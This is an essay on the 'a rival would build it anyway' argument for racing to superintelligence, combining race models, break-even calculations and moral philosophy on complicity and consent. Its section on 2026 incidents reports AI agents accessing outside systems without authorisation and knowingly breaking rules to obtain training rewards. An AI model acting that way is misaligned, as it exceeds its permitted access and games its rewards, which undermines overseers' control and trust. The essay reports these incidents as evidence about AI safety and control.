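China could have no interest in racing today and still build superintelligence eventually, so *b* depends on the period the builder has in mind. Suppose that if the builder holds back, the rival has a 10% chance of building superintelligence in each year that follows. Then *b* is 0.41 over five years and 0.88 over twenty. For the more dangerous rival in earlier examples, *b* would pass the break-even chance of 0.57 after just over eight years. It would pass 0.83, the level at which building lowers the chance of extinction, after about 17 years.

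A builder who uses the twenty-year figure for *b* also has to use a twenty-year figure for *q*. Safety research could make a system the rival finishes in 2046 much less dangerous than one it finishes next year.

Rendall and colleagues expect that, in the long run, better algorithms will let people develop superintelligence on widely accessible hardware. They also cite a 2020 study that found 72 AGI research programmes in 37 countries, several of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. If they are right, *b* is high over several decades whatever China's leaders now intend, and holding back mainly delays superintelligence.

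An American company has to think about a much shorter period, because its nearest rivals are other American companies. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke argue that US companies are racing each other to AGI and using fear of China to justify it. For a single company acting alone, *b* is then close to 1. It may be far lower for the American government, which could restrain all of these companies together.

### Whether the builder creates its own rivals

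The break-even formula uses the chance that the rival builds *if the builder holds back*. But the builder can observe only how the rival behaves while the builder is racing, when the rival may be much more likely to build.

Suppose the more dangerous rival is 90% likely to build if the builder races but only 50% likely to if the builder holds back. The correct value of *b* is then 0.5, which makes holding back worth 0.55. Building is worth 0.5, so the builder should not build. A builder who mistakenly sets *b* at 0.9 will value holding back at 0.27 and will build.

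The history of the leading AI companies suggests that this mistake is easy to make. OpenAI began as a response to Google. Researchers alarmed by OpenAI's pace then founded Anthropic, and xAI also began as a response to OpenAI. Each new company took the existing leader as given, then became another competitor that later founders could cite as a reason to build.

A new company can also make its rivals stronger. Its progress attracts investors to the whole industry. Its staff may leave and take what they know with them, as Anthropic's founders did. Its methods may reach competitors through published research, open models or theft. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) cites an estimate that spying probably brought the Soviet atomic bomb forward by a year or two.

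Governments can provoke each other in a similar way. The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at a meeting in Shanghai said the plan had made things very hard for people in China arguing for safety guardrails. If so, American racing may have raised *q* as well as *b*.

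The forum post *Counter considerations on AI arms races* compares reactions like these with the space race, in which each superpower kept trying to outdo the other's latest achievement. A bet that looks profitable in isolation can be a bad one once others react to it. Rivals might also try to stop a project instead of competing with it. *Please don’t win the AI race* warns, as Katzke and Futerman do, that an American superintelligence project could drive China to drastic preventive action.

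But building can also discourage a rival. A state that knows it is far behind may decide that racing is futile. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this to explain why Argentina and Brazil have not raced to make nuclear weapons, although both have the technical ability. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, which models states deploying risky technologies, finds that a state that is behind waits until it has caught up if the two sides are only moderately adversarial or if the state that is behind is not very capable. This effect is less likely to help today's AI developers, because the leading companies are close together and many American and Chinese officials see the other country as a serious adversary.

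A company's influence also changes over time. If OpenAI's founders had never started it, there might be fewer competitors today, but if OpenAI closed now, Anthropic, Google, xAI and the Chinese developers would carry on with what they have learned. The second premise of the rival argument is therefore truer for a company deciding today than it was for OpenAI in 2015, partly because earlier founders accepted the argument.

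### How a race affects safety

Comparing *p* and *q* is harder because neither is fixed. How careful each developer chooses to be depends on how close its competitors are. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) introduced the model that most later work on this problem starts from.

In the model, *N* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability, *c*, is equally likely to be any value between 0 and μ. Each team then chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

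| Outcome | Payoff to a team |
|---|---|
| Its own system succeeds | 1 |
| Another team's system succeeds | 1 − *e* |
| Disaster | 0 |

The quantity *e*, called enmity, measures how bad another team's success is compared with disaster. In an example from *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021), an *e* of 0.4 means that a firm considers a competitor's victory 40% as bad as a disaster. On the scale used here, *v* is 1 − *e*. There is no counterpart to *n*, because some team always builds.

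In one example, two teams know each other's capabilities, the leader is ahead by 0.2, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can overtake it by cutting its own safety to just under 0.3. Winning is then worth almost 0.3 to the other team and losing is worth 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.25, so it will cut its safety and win. The leader therefore has to lower its own safety level to stay ahead. If the leader chooses 0.4, the other team would have to go below 0.2 to win, and losing is also worth 0.5 × 0.4, or 0.2, so it no longer gains by overtaking. In equilibrium the leader chooses 0.4 and wins, and its system has a 60% chance of causing a disaster.

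If the leader is ahead by Δ and the enmity between the teams is *e*, the leader's safety level is Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1. The leader can therefore be completely safe only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity.

Averaged over all the capabilities the teams might have, the risk depends on what they know.

| What each team knows | Average chance of disaster | Valid while |
|---|---|---|
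| Nobody's capability | 1 − μ/(*eN*) | μ < *eN* |
| Only its own capability | 1 − μ*N*/[(*N* + 1)(*eN* − *e* + 1)] | μ < *eN* − *e* + 1 |
| Everyone's capability | 1 − μ/[*e*(*N* + 1)] | μ < *e* |

Beyond these limits, the first risk is zero and the other two fall towards zero as μ grows. A large μ means differences in ability are large compared with what a team can gain by skipping precautions.

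The first line is the easiest to derive. When nobody knows anyone's capability, all teams choose the same *s*, and each wins with probability 1/*N*. A team that lowers its safety by a tiny amount raises its chance of winning by that amount divided by μ. Winning instead of losing is worth *es*, so the team gains *es*/μ for each unit of safety it gives up. It also loses 1/*N* per unit, because it is less safe in the 1/*N* of cases where it would have won anyway. Setting the gain equal to the loss gives *s* = μ/(*eN*).

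The next table gives the risks when μ is 1, by our calculation.

| | Nobody's capability known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, *e* = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Two teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams, *e* = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| Five teams, *e* = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Halving enmity makes every race in the table safer, because losing to another team is less bad. Bova and colleagues use this to argue for a clause that would make the winner give away part of its profits. If the winner had to give half to causes, and each firm considered money going to those causes 40% as bad as disaster, enmity of 0.5 would effectively fall to about 0.31, and the risk with two teams and all capabilities known would fall from 42% to 28%.

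Adding teams raises the risk unless each team knows only its own capability, in which case it can lower the risk. Only weak teams then take large risks, and the winner is less likely to be weak when there are more teams. For example, when capability matters a great deal (μ = 5) and enmity is 0.5, the risk is about 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two.

Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know their positions in it. A team that knows nothing about its position has little reason to take risks, but teams that know they are weak or have a close competitor cut their precautions.

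### What joining the race does to the risk

The risk depends on the number of teams, so a builder changes it by taking part. With μ at 1, enmity at 0.5 and all capabilities known, the average chance of disaster rises with the number of teams as follows:

| Number of teams | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster | 0% | 42% | 53% | 61% | 67% |

A builder who joins a single rival adds 42 percentage points to the chance of a catastrophe, while one who joins four adds only about six. This gives some support to later entrants' claim that one more company makes little difference, although even six points is a large increase.

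Joining the race can also leave the builder worse off by its own values. If the builder stays out and a single rival builds alone, the rival succeeds safely, which is worth 0.5 to the builder. If the builder joins before either team knows its capability, its expected value is only 0.44, because the race makes disaster likely whoever wins. When enmity is 1, the rival's success is worth nothing to the builder, so joining is better, with an expected value of 0.17.

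These results depend on a lone team being perfectly safe. With nobody to beat, it has no reason to skip precautions, and in this model precautions always work. A rival that was careless by nature, or that didn't know how to make superintelligence safe at any speed, would be dangerous even without competition. Someone who makes the rival argument has to believe that the rival is dangerous for reasons like these, not only because it is racing the builder.

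### When it helps to know a rival's strength

In *Racing to the Precipice*, even the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu and colleagues allow for luck. If *k* is a state's capability minus its safety, state 1 beats state 2 with probability

exp(*mk*₁) / [exp(*mk*₁) + exp(*mk*₂)]

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.1 gives a 52% chance of winning when *m* is 1, 62% when it is 5 and 88% when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting a little safety then buys a much better chance of victory.

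When both states' capabilities are public, states that are far apart compete less, but states that are close cut their precautions sharply. In one example, with μ at 1.44 and enmity at 0.9, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge when *m*, the decisiveness of the race, is below about 6, and more dangerous above that. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect races to be less decisive early on, when nobody knows which research will work. Openness may therefore help early in a race and do harm near the end.

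The missile race of the 1950s illustrates the danger of secrecy. Soviet leaders exaggerated how many long-range missiles they had, hoping that the United States would back down. Instead, the Americans believed they were behind and built faster. By 1961, when they learned the truth, they had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. Anyone estimating *b* could misjudge a rival's progress as badly as American leaders did.

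In *Racing to Ruin*, slow news prolongs the race because firms are waiting to hear that a rival has stopped. This is consistent with the finding that information can be dangerous, which concerns news of a rival's strength that can lead a firm to cut its precautions. Together, these results suggest that an agreement might do well to reveal whether each party is keeping to it, but as little as possible about who is ahead.

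A careful builder may become less careful when racing a careless rival. Emery-Xu and colleagues expect democracies to care more than autocracies about avoiding a disaster, but in their model a democracy chooses less safety against an autocracy that cuts corners than against another democracy. A builder who estimates *p* from its own past conduct may therefore set it too low.

The other result concerns races in which the loser's system also affects the danger, perhaps because both states run risky tests. Each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions, so it takes fewer. If both states contribute equally to overall safety, enmity is 0.9, and neither state knows its own capability, their safety level can fall to as little as 55% of what it would be if only the winner's system mattered.

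### Whether it matters who builds

All of these models assume that a developer can make its system safer by going more slowly. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think nobody now has that option. *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*, a page on the website for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that it makes no difference whether "good guys" or "bad guys" build superintelligence, because everyone will die either way.

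They first claim that modern techniques do not produce AI that does what its operators intend. People usually solve problems like this through trial and error, but a failed attempt at superintelligence could leave nobody to try again. They consider AI engineers worse placed than the operators of the Chernobyl reactor, who caused a disaster by neglecting the careful safety manuals for a well-understood machine. AI engineers have no such manual, because nobody understands the inside of these systems well enough to write one. They therefore argue that a developer's good intentions don't help, since an AI doesn't take on the preferences of whoever builds it.

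If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, *p* and *q* are both close to 1. With both at 99%, *v* at 0.5 and *n* at 0.9, the break-even chance that the rival will build is above 0.99, so even a small doubt about whether it will is a reason to hold back. The rival's politics hardly matter, because people would almost certainly not survive to live under its rule.

Developers who think it matters who builds AI often talk about politics more than engineering. In its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan, OpenAI said it wanted "American-led AI built on democratic principles" to prevail over authoritarian Chinese AI. Amodei has described an "entente strategy", in which allied countries would advance quickly and restrict their rivals' access to chips. They would then offer authoritarian countries a share of AI's economic benefits in return for becoming liberal democracies. Those that refused would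 face a superior AI-equipped military. These are arguments for a low *v*, but they work only if the winner can control its system, which Yudkowsky and Soares deny.

Aschenbrenner made an argument about *p* itself, writing that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver" because the leader could use part of its lead to make its system safe. *Racing to the Precipice* partly supports him. In its model, with enmity at 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.5 can be completely safe, but one ahead by 0.1 has an 80% chance of causing a disaster. The argument therefore requires a large lead, which the leader may lose if its efforts frighten its rival into speeding up.

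Rendall and colleagues also doubt the assumptions behind Aschenbrenner's plan. One is that the United States could reach superintelligence without China starting a war to prevent it, and could then either pressure China into accepting an American safety regime or overthrow its government without unacceptable losses. Another is that Washington would make safety a priority. They write that the Trump administration has shown little concern for whether superintelligence would be properly aligned.

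It isn't clear that a Chinese system would be the less safe one. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke point out that the Chinese government has been working on a national AI law since 2023, although policymakers often hear that there is little discussion of AI risk in China and little intention to regulate. In February 2025, leading Chinese experts launched an association, with government support, as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. These steps show official interest in safety, but not how well any Chinese company could control a superintelligence.

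The dispute is partly about how much control developers can achieve in the time they have. If careful work has no effect, Yudkowsky and Soares are right that who builds the technology makes no difference to survival. If it has some effect, building lowers the chance of extinction only if the builder is careful enough to keep *p* below *bq*. Against a rival with a *q* of 50%, *p* has to be below 45% if *b* is 0.9, and below 35% if *b* is 0.7. A company would have to be substantially safer than its rival, and would need some way of knowing that it was.

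### What the incidents of 2026 show

AI agents are systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by running programs or using websites. In 2026, agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all reached outside systems without authorisation during testing or training. Rendall and colleagues cite reports on some of these incidents as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules meant to constrain them when doing so helps them obtain rewards in training.

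The incidents make it harder for any of the four companies to claim its systems are under control. The companies differ in their leaders, their history and how much they say about safety, but all of them had the same kind of failure. That is some evidence that they share a problem with present methods, as Yudkowsky and Soares claim. It also makes the flammable house model, in which one unknown determines whether any system is safe, look more realistic than one in which each developer's risk is independent.

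But the incidents don't prove their stronger claim that careful work is useless. The agents were far less capable than a superintelligence, people discovered what the agents had done, and developers can learn from failures that kill no one. A pessimist would answer that a more capable system might hide its actions better, so success in correcting today's agents may not carry over to it.

The incidents also do not show which developer is safest, because companies differ in how much they test, how capable their agents are and how much they disclose. Suppose a careful company has one incident per 1,000 test runs and does 10,000 runs, while a careless one has five per 1,000 but does only 1,000 runs. The careful company would have about ten incidents to report and the careless one about five. A developer that reports nothing may have excellent controls, or it may not have looked. For the same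 reason, a lack of reports from Chinese companies would not be evidence that their systems are safer or more dangerous than American ones.

A fair comparison would need the rate of incidents for similar agents doing similar tasks, preferably measured by outsiders. It would also help to know how quickly each company noticed problems and what it gave up to fix them, including whether it paused training.

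The incidents can change the decision even if they give no evidence about relative safety. Suppose they raise a builder's estimate of *p* from 20% to 40%, and of *q* from 25% to 45%. The rival's system is still five percentage points more dangerous than the builder's. But with *v* at 0.5 and *n* at 0.9, the break-even chance rises from 0.19 to 0.48, because the builder now gives up much more by building if the rival would not have built.

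## Whether "someone else would do it" excuses the builder

Building might be wrong even if the builder is right that its rival would otherwise build a more dangerous system. Philosophers have argued about this since the 1970s, often using examples about weapons scientists. Much of their disagreement is about whether it matters who does the harm if someone will do it anyway.

### George and the weapons laboratory

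In a 1973 critique of utilitarianism, the British philosopher Bernard Williams described George, a chemist who has just earned his doctorate but is in poor health and can't find work. His wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist isn't keen on chemical warfare either, but he points out that the research will continue without George. If George refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples who would probably pursue the research with more zeal.

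A utilitarian compares the results. If George accepts the job, his family has an income instead of staying poor, and the research goes more slowly than if he refuses. The utilitarian therefore concludes that he should accept, and will usually think this obvious.

Williams also described Jim, a traveller who arrives in a South American town as soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives. The captain offers to free nineteen of them if Jim will shoot one, and the captives beg Jim to accept. Utilitarians again think he obviously should. Williams thought many people would doubt that utilitarians were right about George. He claimed only that the answer wasn't obvious in Jim's case.

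Williams objected that utilitarianism leaves no room for the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. If only results count, George is as responsible for the research he fails to slow down as for any he does himself. Pomona College's *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (2021), a set of course notes, separates this point from a related one about integrity, which Williams emphasized more. By integrity he meant wholeness more than honesty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bernard Williams* describes much of his work as an attempt to keep moral theory from alienating people from their deepest values. George's opposition to chemical weapons is one of those values, and utilitarianism requires him to set it aside whenever other people's plans mean that doing so would have better results.

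Williams thought a utilitarian could not make room for George's values by counting the distress the job would cause him. If taking the job has the best results, then George's distress is irrational by utilitarian standards. And if irrational feelings count, a prejudiced majority could justify expelling a harmless minority because it disliked having them around.

Utilitarians can instead call George's refusal self-indulgent, since he avoids taking part in the work while others face deadlier weapons. Williams answered that this persuades only people who already see their own feelings from a utilitarian point of view. Others take their reluctance as a sign that the act is wrong, not as an unpleasant experience to weigh against the benefits.

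The philosopher Jonathan Glover was not convinced, and argued in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) that moral feelings often conflict, so people can overrule some of them without losing their integrity. Someone revolted by experiments on animals may consider their medical benefits and decide that the first reaction was exaggerated. Feelings can also outlast the beliefs behind them, as when an atheist who went to church as a child feels guilty about staying in bed on Sunday.

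Glover called the refusal to take part the Solzhenitsyn principle, after the novelist's remark that lies may come into the world, and even dominate it, but not through him. Glover objected that when taking part would do more good, people who follow this principle keep their own hands clean, but others will probably suffer for it.

That objection has force against a company that holds back when building would have made everyone safer. But the utilitarian case for George taking the job depends on his working less energetically than the other chemist would. A company that builds to beat its rival has to work at least as fast as the rival, so it can make people safer only by building a safer system. It needs evidence that *p* is below *bq*, while George needed to know only that he was less keen than the other chemist.

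### The argument from no difference

In his essay, Glover considers a scientist who admits that his country would do better not to develop chemical weapons, but says, truthfully, that someone else will do the work if he doesn't. People defended British arms sales to South Africa in the same way. Glover finds the argument hard to refute, although it seems to justify far too much. Someone will always be willing to work as a hired killer or run a gas chamber, but few of us would accept this defence from them.

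One familiar reply to this excuse is to ask what would happen if everyone did the same. Glover thought this reply failed because the answer depends on how we describe the act. It would be terrible if all scientists worked on chemical weapons, but a scientist who uses this excuse is only proposing that people take such jobs when someone equally qualified would otherwise take them. The test gives the same answer for that rule as asking what difference he makes. We could forbid him to consider what others will do, but the test might then require a nuclear-armed state to disarm alone, even if its rivals would destroy it.

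Glover thought it more promising to look at the side effects. A scientist who refuses can do useful research that his replacement might never have done. Refusing on principle makes weapons research a little less respectable and lets him campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, the habit of deceit may spread to the rest of his life.

Side effects can also reinforce themselves, which Glover called a spiral. His example was a run on a currency, in which falling confidence leads people to stop buying it, and confidence then falls further. Williams reasonably doubted that George, an unknown chemist, would influence anyone, because his choice was private and other people had probably made up their minds. But a new AI company attracts investors and provokes competitors, as OpenAI did, and these effects could easily outweigh any benefit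 from replacing a rival.

Glover conceded that side effects won't always defeat the argument. He accepted that the scientist could take the job if the scientist was too obscure to influence anyone, had a large family to support and had almost no chance of other work.

Employees sometimes make the weaker claim that their contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered with a story about a hundred bandits who each steal one villager's lunch, a bowl of a hundred beans. A week later they have moral doubts, so each bandit takes one bean from every villager's bowl instead. Each believes he has harmed no one, because nobody would notice the loss of one bean, but the villagers go as hungry as before. Glover concluded that if a hundred acts together cause a noticeable harm, each person has caused a hundredth of it.

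Extinction either happens or doesn't, but an employee can add to its probability. In a chapter of *Reasons and Persons* on mistakes in moral mathematics, Parfit argued that we should not ignore even a one-in-a-million chance when the stakes are very high. Engineers who ignored such a chance for every component of every nuclear reactor would soon cause a catastrophe. With a world population of roughly eight billion, work that raises the chance of extinction by one in a million causes about 8,000 deaths in expectation. Work that lowers the chance by the same amount saves as many people in expectation, so an employee can't dismiss small effects in either direction.

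### When two builders cite each other

In another of Parfit's examples, X and Y shoot someone at the same moment, and either bullet would have been enough to kill him. He would still have died if only one of them had fired, so neither X nor Y made a difference. Parfit thought it absurd to conclude that neither did anything wrong. He argued that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm someone, even if the outcome would have been the same without it.

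Suppose two companies each build a superintelligence, and either system alone would kill everyone. Each company says the other would have built one anyway, and both may be telling the truth, but together they have killed everyone.

Parfit held that the group responsible for a harm is the smallest one whose members could have prevented it by all acting differently. When X and Y both shoot, that group is the two of them. But in another of his cases, only X is responsible. X tricks a man into drinking a poison that will soon cause a painful death. Y can save another person's life only by doing something that will kill the poisoned man immediately and painlessly, and does it because the man is about to die anyway. Parfit called X the real murderer, because X could have prevented the death on his own by not using the poison. Y did what he ought to do, because he saved a life and made nobody worse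 off.

A builder who makes the rival argument claims to be like Y. Whether the claim is true depends on what each party would have done if the other had held back.

| If the other had held back | Who could have prevented the catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both would still have built | Only the two together |
| The rival would have built, but the builder would not | The rival alone |
| Neither would have built | Either of them |

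If the builder and the rival would each have built the technology whatever the other did, they are like the two people who shot the same victim. If only the rival would have, the builder is like Y, provided its own building does some good, such as lowering the risk. If neither would have, the builder is wrong to say the rival would have done it anyway, because the rival would have held back if the builder had.

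That last case is the bad equilibrium of a stag hunt. According to Parfit, someone in it who has made the best choice given what others are doing may still not have done what they ought. He thought they should also ask whether they belong to a group that could do better by acting together. If they could persuade the group to do so, they ought to.

People also object that if every builder can use this excuse, nobody is responsible for the result. Researchers who study responsibility formally call this a "responsibility gap". They often start from the principle that people are morally responsible for what they have done only if they could have done otherwise, which the philosopher Harry Frankfurt stated in 1969 in order to criticise it. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) applies the principle to two factories that each dump enough of a pollutant to kill the fish. Neither factory could have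 saved the fish by holding back, so under this principle neither counts as responsible.

Parfit's account denies that making no difference is enough to show that someone did nothing wrong. It applies even if both parties are right that someone else would build the technology. The builder can correctly reply that an excuse isn't false just because two parties can use it, but this doesn't count against Parfit's account.

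The order of events matters too. If one factory acts first and the second would follow a good example, the first could save the fish after all. AI companies watch one another for years, so they have more chance to set an example than two people firing at the same instant.

*Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) defines a procedure as "gap-free" if, whatever the outcome, at least one party could have prevented it. Two builders with no authority above them have no gap-free procedure, but a government able to stop both would create one.

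### Causing a catastrophe and failing to prevent one

Many people think it is worse to kill someone than to let them die. On this view, a builder whose system kills everyone acts worse than one who holds back and fails to prevent a rival's system from doing so.

The more dangerous rival from earlier has a *q* of 60%. If it is 90% likely to build, the chance of extinction is 54% when the builder holds back and 50% when it builds. Building lowers the risk by four percentage points, but this is the net result of two much larger effects. If the two systems' risks are independent, there are four possibilities.

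| What would happen | Chance | What building does |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction either way | 27% | Makes no difference to survival |
| Extinction only if the builder builds | 23% | Kills people who would have lived |
| Extinction only if the builder holds back | 27% | Saves people who would have died |
| Survival either way | 23% | Makes no difference to survival |

Someone who thinks killing is no worse than failing to save will favour building, since 27% is more than 23%, but will favour holding back if they think killing is more than about 1.2 times as bad.

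If both systems share the same weaknesses, rejecting building requires a stronger belief that killing people is worse than failing to save them. Suppose the builder's system would fail only in circumstances where the rival's would fail too. Building would then have a 5% chance of killing people who would otherwise have lived, because this could happen only if the rival was never going to build. It would have a 9% chance of saving people. Killing people would therefore have to be more than 1.8 times as bad as failing to save them to justify not building.

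Glover doubted that the distinction between acting and failing to act matters this much. If it did, then even ignoring the other nineteen captives, Jim would do much worse by shooting a man than by refusing when he knows a soldier will shoot the same man, although the victim gains nothing from Jim's refusal.

This reply is weaker when applied to AI. Jim knows what the captain will do, but the builder is guessing what its rival will do, and so might kill some people who would otherwise have lived.

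### Risk without consent

The captives asked Jim to shoot, but most of the people an AI company puts at risk have had no chance to agree or refuse. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson proposes that everyone has a right not to be exposed to risks of harm by others. He allows exceptions, because an absolute right would forbid almost everything, including driving to work. Someone may impose a risk if it is part of a fair system of risk-taking that benefits the people exposed to it. Pedestrians face some danger from cars, for example, but they can also drive or take a bus under the same rules. A builder would have to show that the people it endangers get a fair share of the benefits.

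In *Contractualism and social risk*, Frick (2015) defends a test of whether a risk can be justified to each person, based on their prospects before anyone knows who will be harmed. A vaccine that will kill a few unknown people can pass this test if it gives everyone a better chance of survival.

A builder that lowers everyone's risk from 54% to 50% might pass this test too, even without their consent. But if *b* is 0.7, the risk from holding back is only 42%, and someone who doesn't care who wins could object that the builder has, for its own purposes, raised their chance of dying.

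People who impose useful risks often justify them partly by compensating the victims. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* examines this practice. When the risk is extinction, a builder could compensate people only in advance, for instance with a share of its profits.

Governments might give or refuse permission on behalf of their citizens. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that the human right to life gives states an international obligation to regulate AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites a public statement, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a ban on superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and a scientific consensus that it will be safe. Public support is easier to obtain than everyone's consent, but a majority in the builder's country could not consent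 for people in other countries.

The builder's best reply is that the rival won't ask for anyone's consent either. If the builder waits for consent that never comes, people may face a larger risk from the rival that they also didn't agree to. This argument can justify acting without consent if the risk estimates behind it are good, but it doesn't explain why the builder shouldn't ask.

### Justification and excuse

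The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished two ways of defending an action. Someone who offers a justification accepts responsibility but denies that the act was wrong. Someone who offers an excuse admits that it was wrong but doesn't accept full responsibility.

The argument that a rival would build the technology anyway is a justification, meaning that if it succeeds, the builder was right to build. If it fails, the rival's readiness isn't much of an excuse, because it doesn't show that the builder was ignorant or had no choice. Similarly, a person who shoots someone can't reduce his blame by pointing out that another person fired too.

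Honest mistakes and pressure are better excuses. If a builder had good but misleading evidence that its rival was close to success, building was a mistake, but we would blame it less than a builder that stood to make billions and never checked how close its rival was. Pressure could partly excuse George, whose family needs the money. A founder who could easily earn a living some other way would have a much weaker claim to that excuse.

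Glover also warned against confusing judgements about acts with judgements about people. If Jim says he can't bring himself to shoot, we may admire his horror of killing and still think he made the wrong decision. Similarly, a builder could do the right thing out of greed or the wrong thing out of a sincere wish to protect people.

Excuses are for judging what someone has already done. A builder who is still deciding, and who thinks building would be wrong but forgivable, has concluded that it shouldn't build.

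### What an honest builder would still owe

Even a builder with a good justification owes people an honest account of the risk. They can't judge whether building makes them safer unless they know the builder's estimates of *p*, *q* and *b*, and the reasons for those estimates.

Glover thought that when the argument from no difference is sound, it may sometimes be better not to publicise it. The worry, according to Pomona College's *Ethical Theory Spring 2021* (2021), is that people would use bad versions of the argument to rationalise terrible behaviour. The history of AI companies gives this some support, since one founder after another has cited an existing competitor. But if a builder keeps its reasoning secret, nobody else can correct it, and people have to bear a risk without knowing why.

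The philosopher Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025 to help design the character of its AI model, Claude, and explained his reasoning in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*. He thought the company was good for the world on balance, because he felt worse about a world without it, but he was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also thought it could be right to work for a company that did more harm than good, provided his own work there did good overall.

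Carlsmith considered several of the side effects that Glover had in mind. One was that Anthropic already employed so many AI safety researchers that another might be more useful elsewhere. Parfit had made a similar point about people pouring water into a cart for thirsty men. Once the cart is full, another pint only makes it overflow. Carlsmith thought his particular work would do more good at Anthropic, but accepted that he was adding to the concentration of safety researchers there.

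Before joining, he also agreed with the company that it would have to approve what he published about his work there, but that he could write freely on other subjects if he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If working there kept him from writing publicly as he wanted to, he would see that as a strong reason to leave.

A builder that says it must build because of a rival must also be willing to stop if the rival stops. By Parfit's account, a builder can claim to be like Y only if it would have held back had its rival done so. It should therefore announce in advance what evidence would make it stop, and let others check whether it keeps its word. Joseph Rotblat left the Manhattan Project after learning that Germany had given up on a bomb, and some AI employees have publicly supported a ban or pause that would cover their own company.

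Finally, a rival's threat doesn't entitle the builder to extra profit. A company may need a great deal of money to keep up and to pay for safety work, but it would need another argument for keeping the rest. A company that would not build without this surplus is building partly for profit. Committing in advance to give the surplus away, as under the windfall clause that Bova and colleagues propose, would therefore be good evidence that the rival was its real reason for building.

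Employees who own shares have the same problem on a smaller scale. Carlsmith planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value, though he recognised that money might still affect his judgement. A commenter on Carlsmith's essay suggested that warnings about AI may be more credible when they go against the speaker's financial interests. But a builder who makes the rival argument also claims that its system would be safer than the rival's, and this reassurance is harder to believe from someone who profits from it.

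## Options besides building and watching

Anyone who is building only because of a rival ought to want someone to stop them both. In *Safety researchers should take a public stance*, Bagiński and Buteau address this point to people who joined AI companies to make them safer. They write that many of these people think the race is unacceptably likely to end in human extinction or disempowerment, and would prefer a ban on AGI. Bagiński and Buteau urge them to say so publicly.

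A commenter on the post distinguished warning that AI carries a lot of risk from saying "please shut everyone down including me". Anyone who accepts the rival argument should be willing to ask for the shutdown, since they build only because others are allowed to. The commenter found it conspicuous that company leaders don't ask for it, and had heard similar reactions from several elected officials.

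People at the companies had different reasons for keeping quiet. An OpenAI employee opposed any pause because it would deprive people of AI's benefits and let computing power accumulate for use when the pause ended. The employee would have supported banning dangerous superintelligence in advance, but wanted to build other AI whatever rivals did. A Google DeepMind researcher thought a ban sounded good in theory but had no political chance, and that calling for one would reduce their own influence inside the company. The researcher's argument supports premise 4, that no third option exists, but its strength depends on how small the chance of a ban is.

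### How likely an agreement has to be

"Holding back" has so far meant doing nothing else to change what the rival does. Suppose the builder instead seeks an agreement that nobody will build. Let *a* be the chance of getting one, and *f* the value of the builder's position if the attempt fails. Seeking an agreement is worth *an* + (1 − *a*)*f*, and it beats building when this is more than 1 − *p*, or

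*a* > (1 − *p* − *f*) / (*n* − *f*)

In our own illustration, with *n* at 0.9 and *p* at 0.5, *a* has to exceed 20% if *f* is 0.4, and about 43% if *f* is 0.2. An *f* of 0.4 is roughly the value of holding back when the more dangerous rival was 70% likely to build, and 0.2 is the value if that rival is certain to build.

A builder whose talks fail can often still build, though it may have lost time. In the next table, *n* is 0.9, *v* is 0.5, and *q* is 25%, 60% and 90% in the three rows. In the last column, if talks fail, the builder has an even chance of finishing first, and the first system settles the race.

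| *p* | Chance needed if failure means the rival builds alone | Chance needed if failure means an even race |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 81% | 68% |
| 50% | 43% | 27% |
| 90% | 6% | 3% |

If someone thinks catastrophe is nearly certain, they can't dismiss an agreement just because it is unlikely, since a one-in-sixteen chance of success would be enough to justify pursuing it. But a person who puts *p* at 20% can reasonably ask for much better odds.

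The threshold is lower for people who care only about survival. In the middle row, the chance of extinction is 60% if the rival builds alone and 50% if the builder goes ahead. Seeking an agreement therefore lowers the danger if it has more than about a 17% chance of success. If that chance is between 17% and 43%, the builder would prefer to build even though seeking an agreement would be safer for everyone.

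### Restraint without a world government

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complains that people treat partial success as failure. They count a temporary delay as no delay, and call a regulation worthless if it would miss some dangerous projects. She thinks many of them take "slowing down AI" to mean either terrorism or an implausible global agreement.

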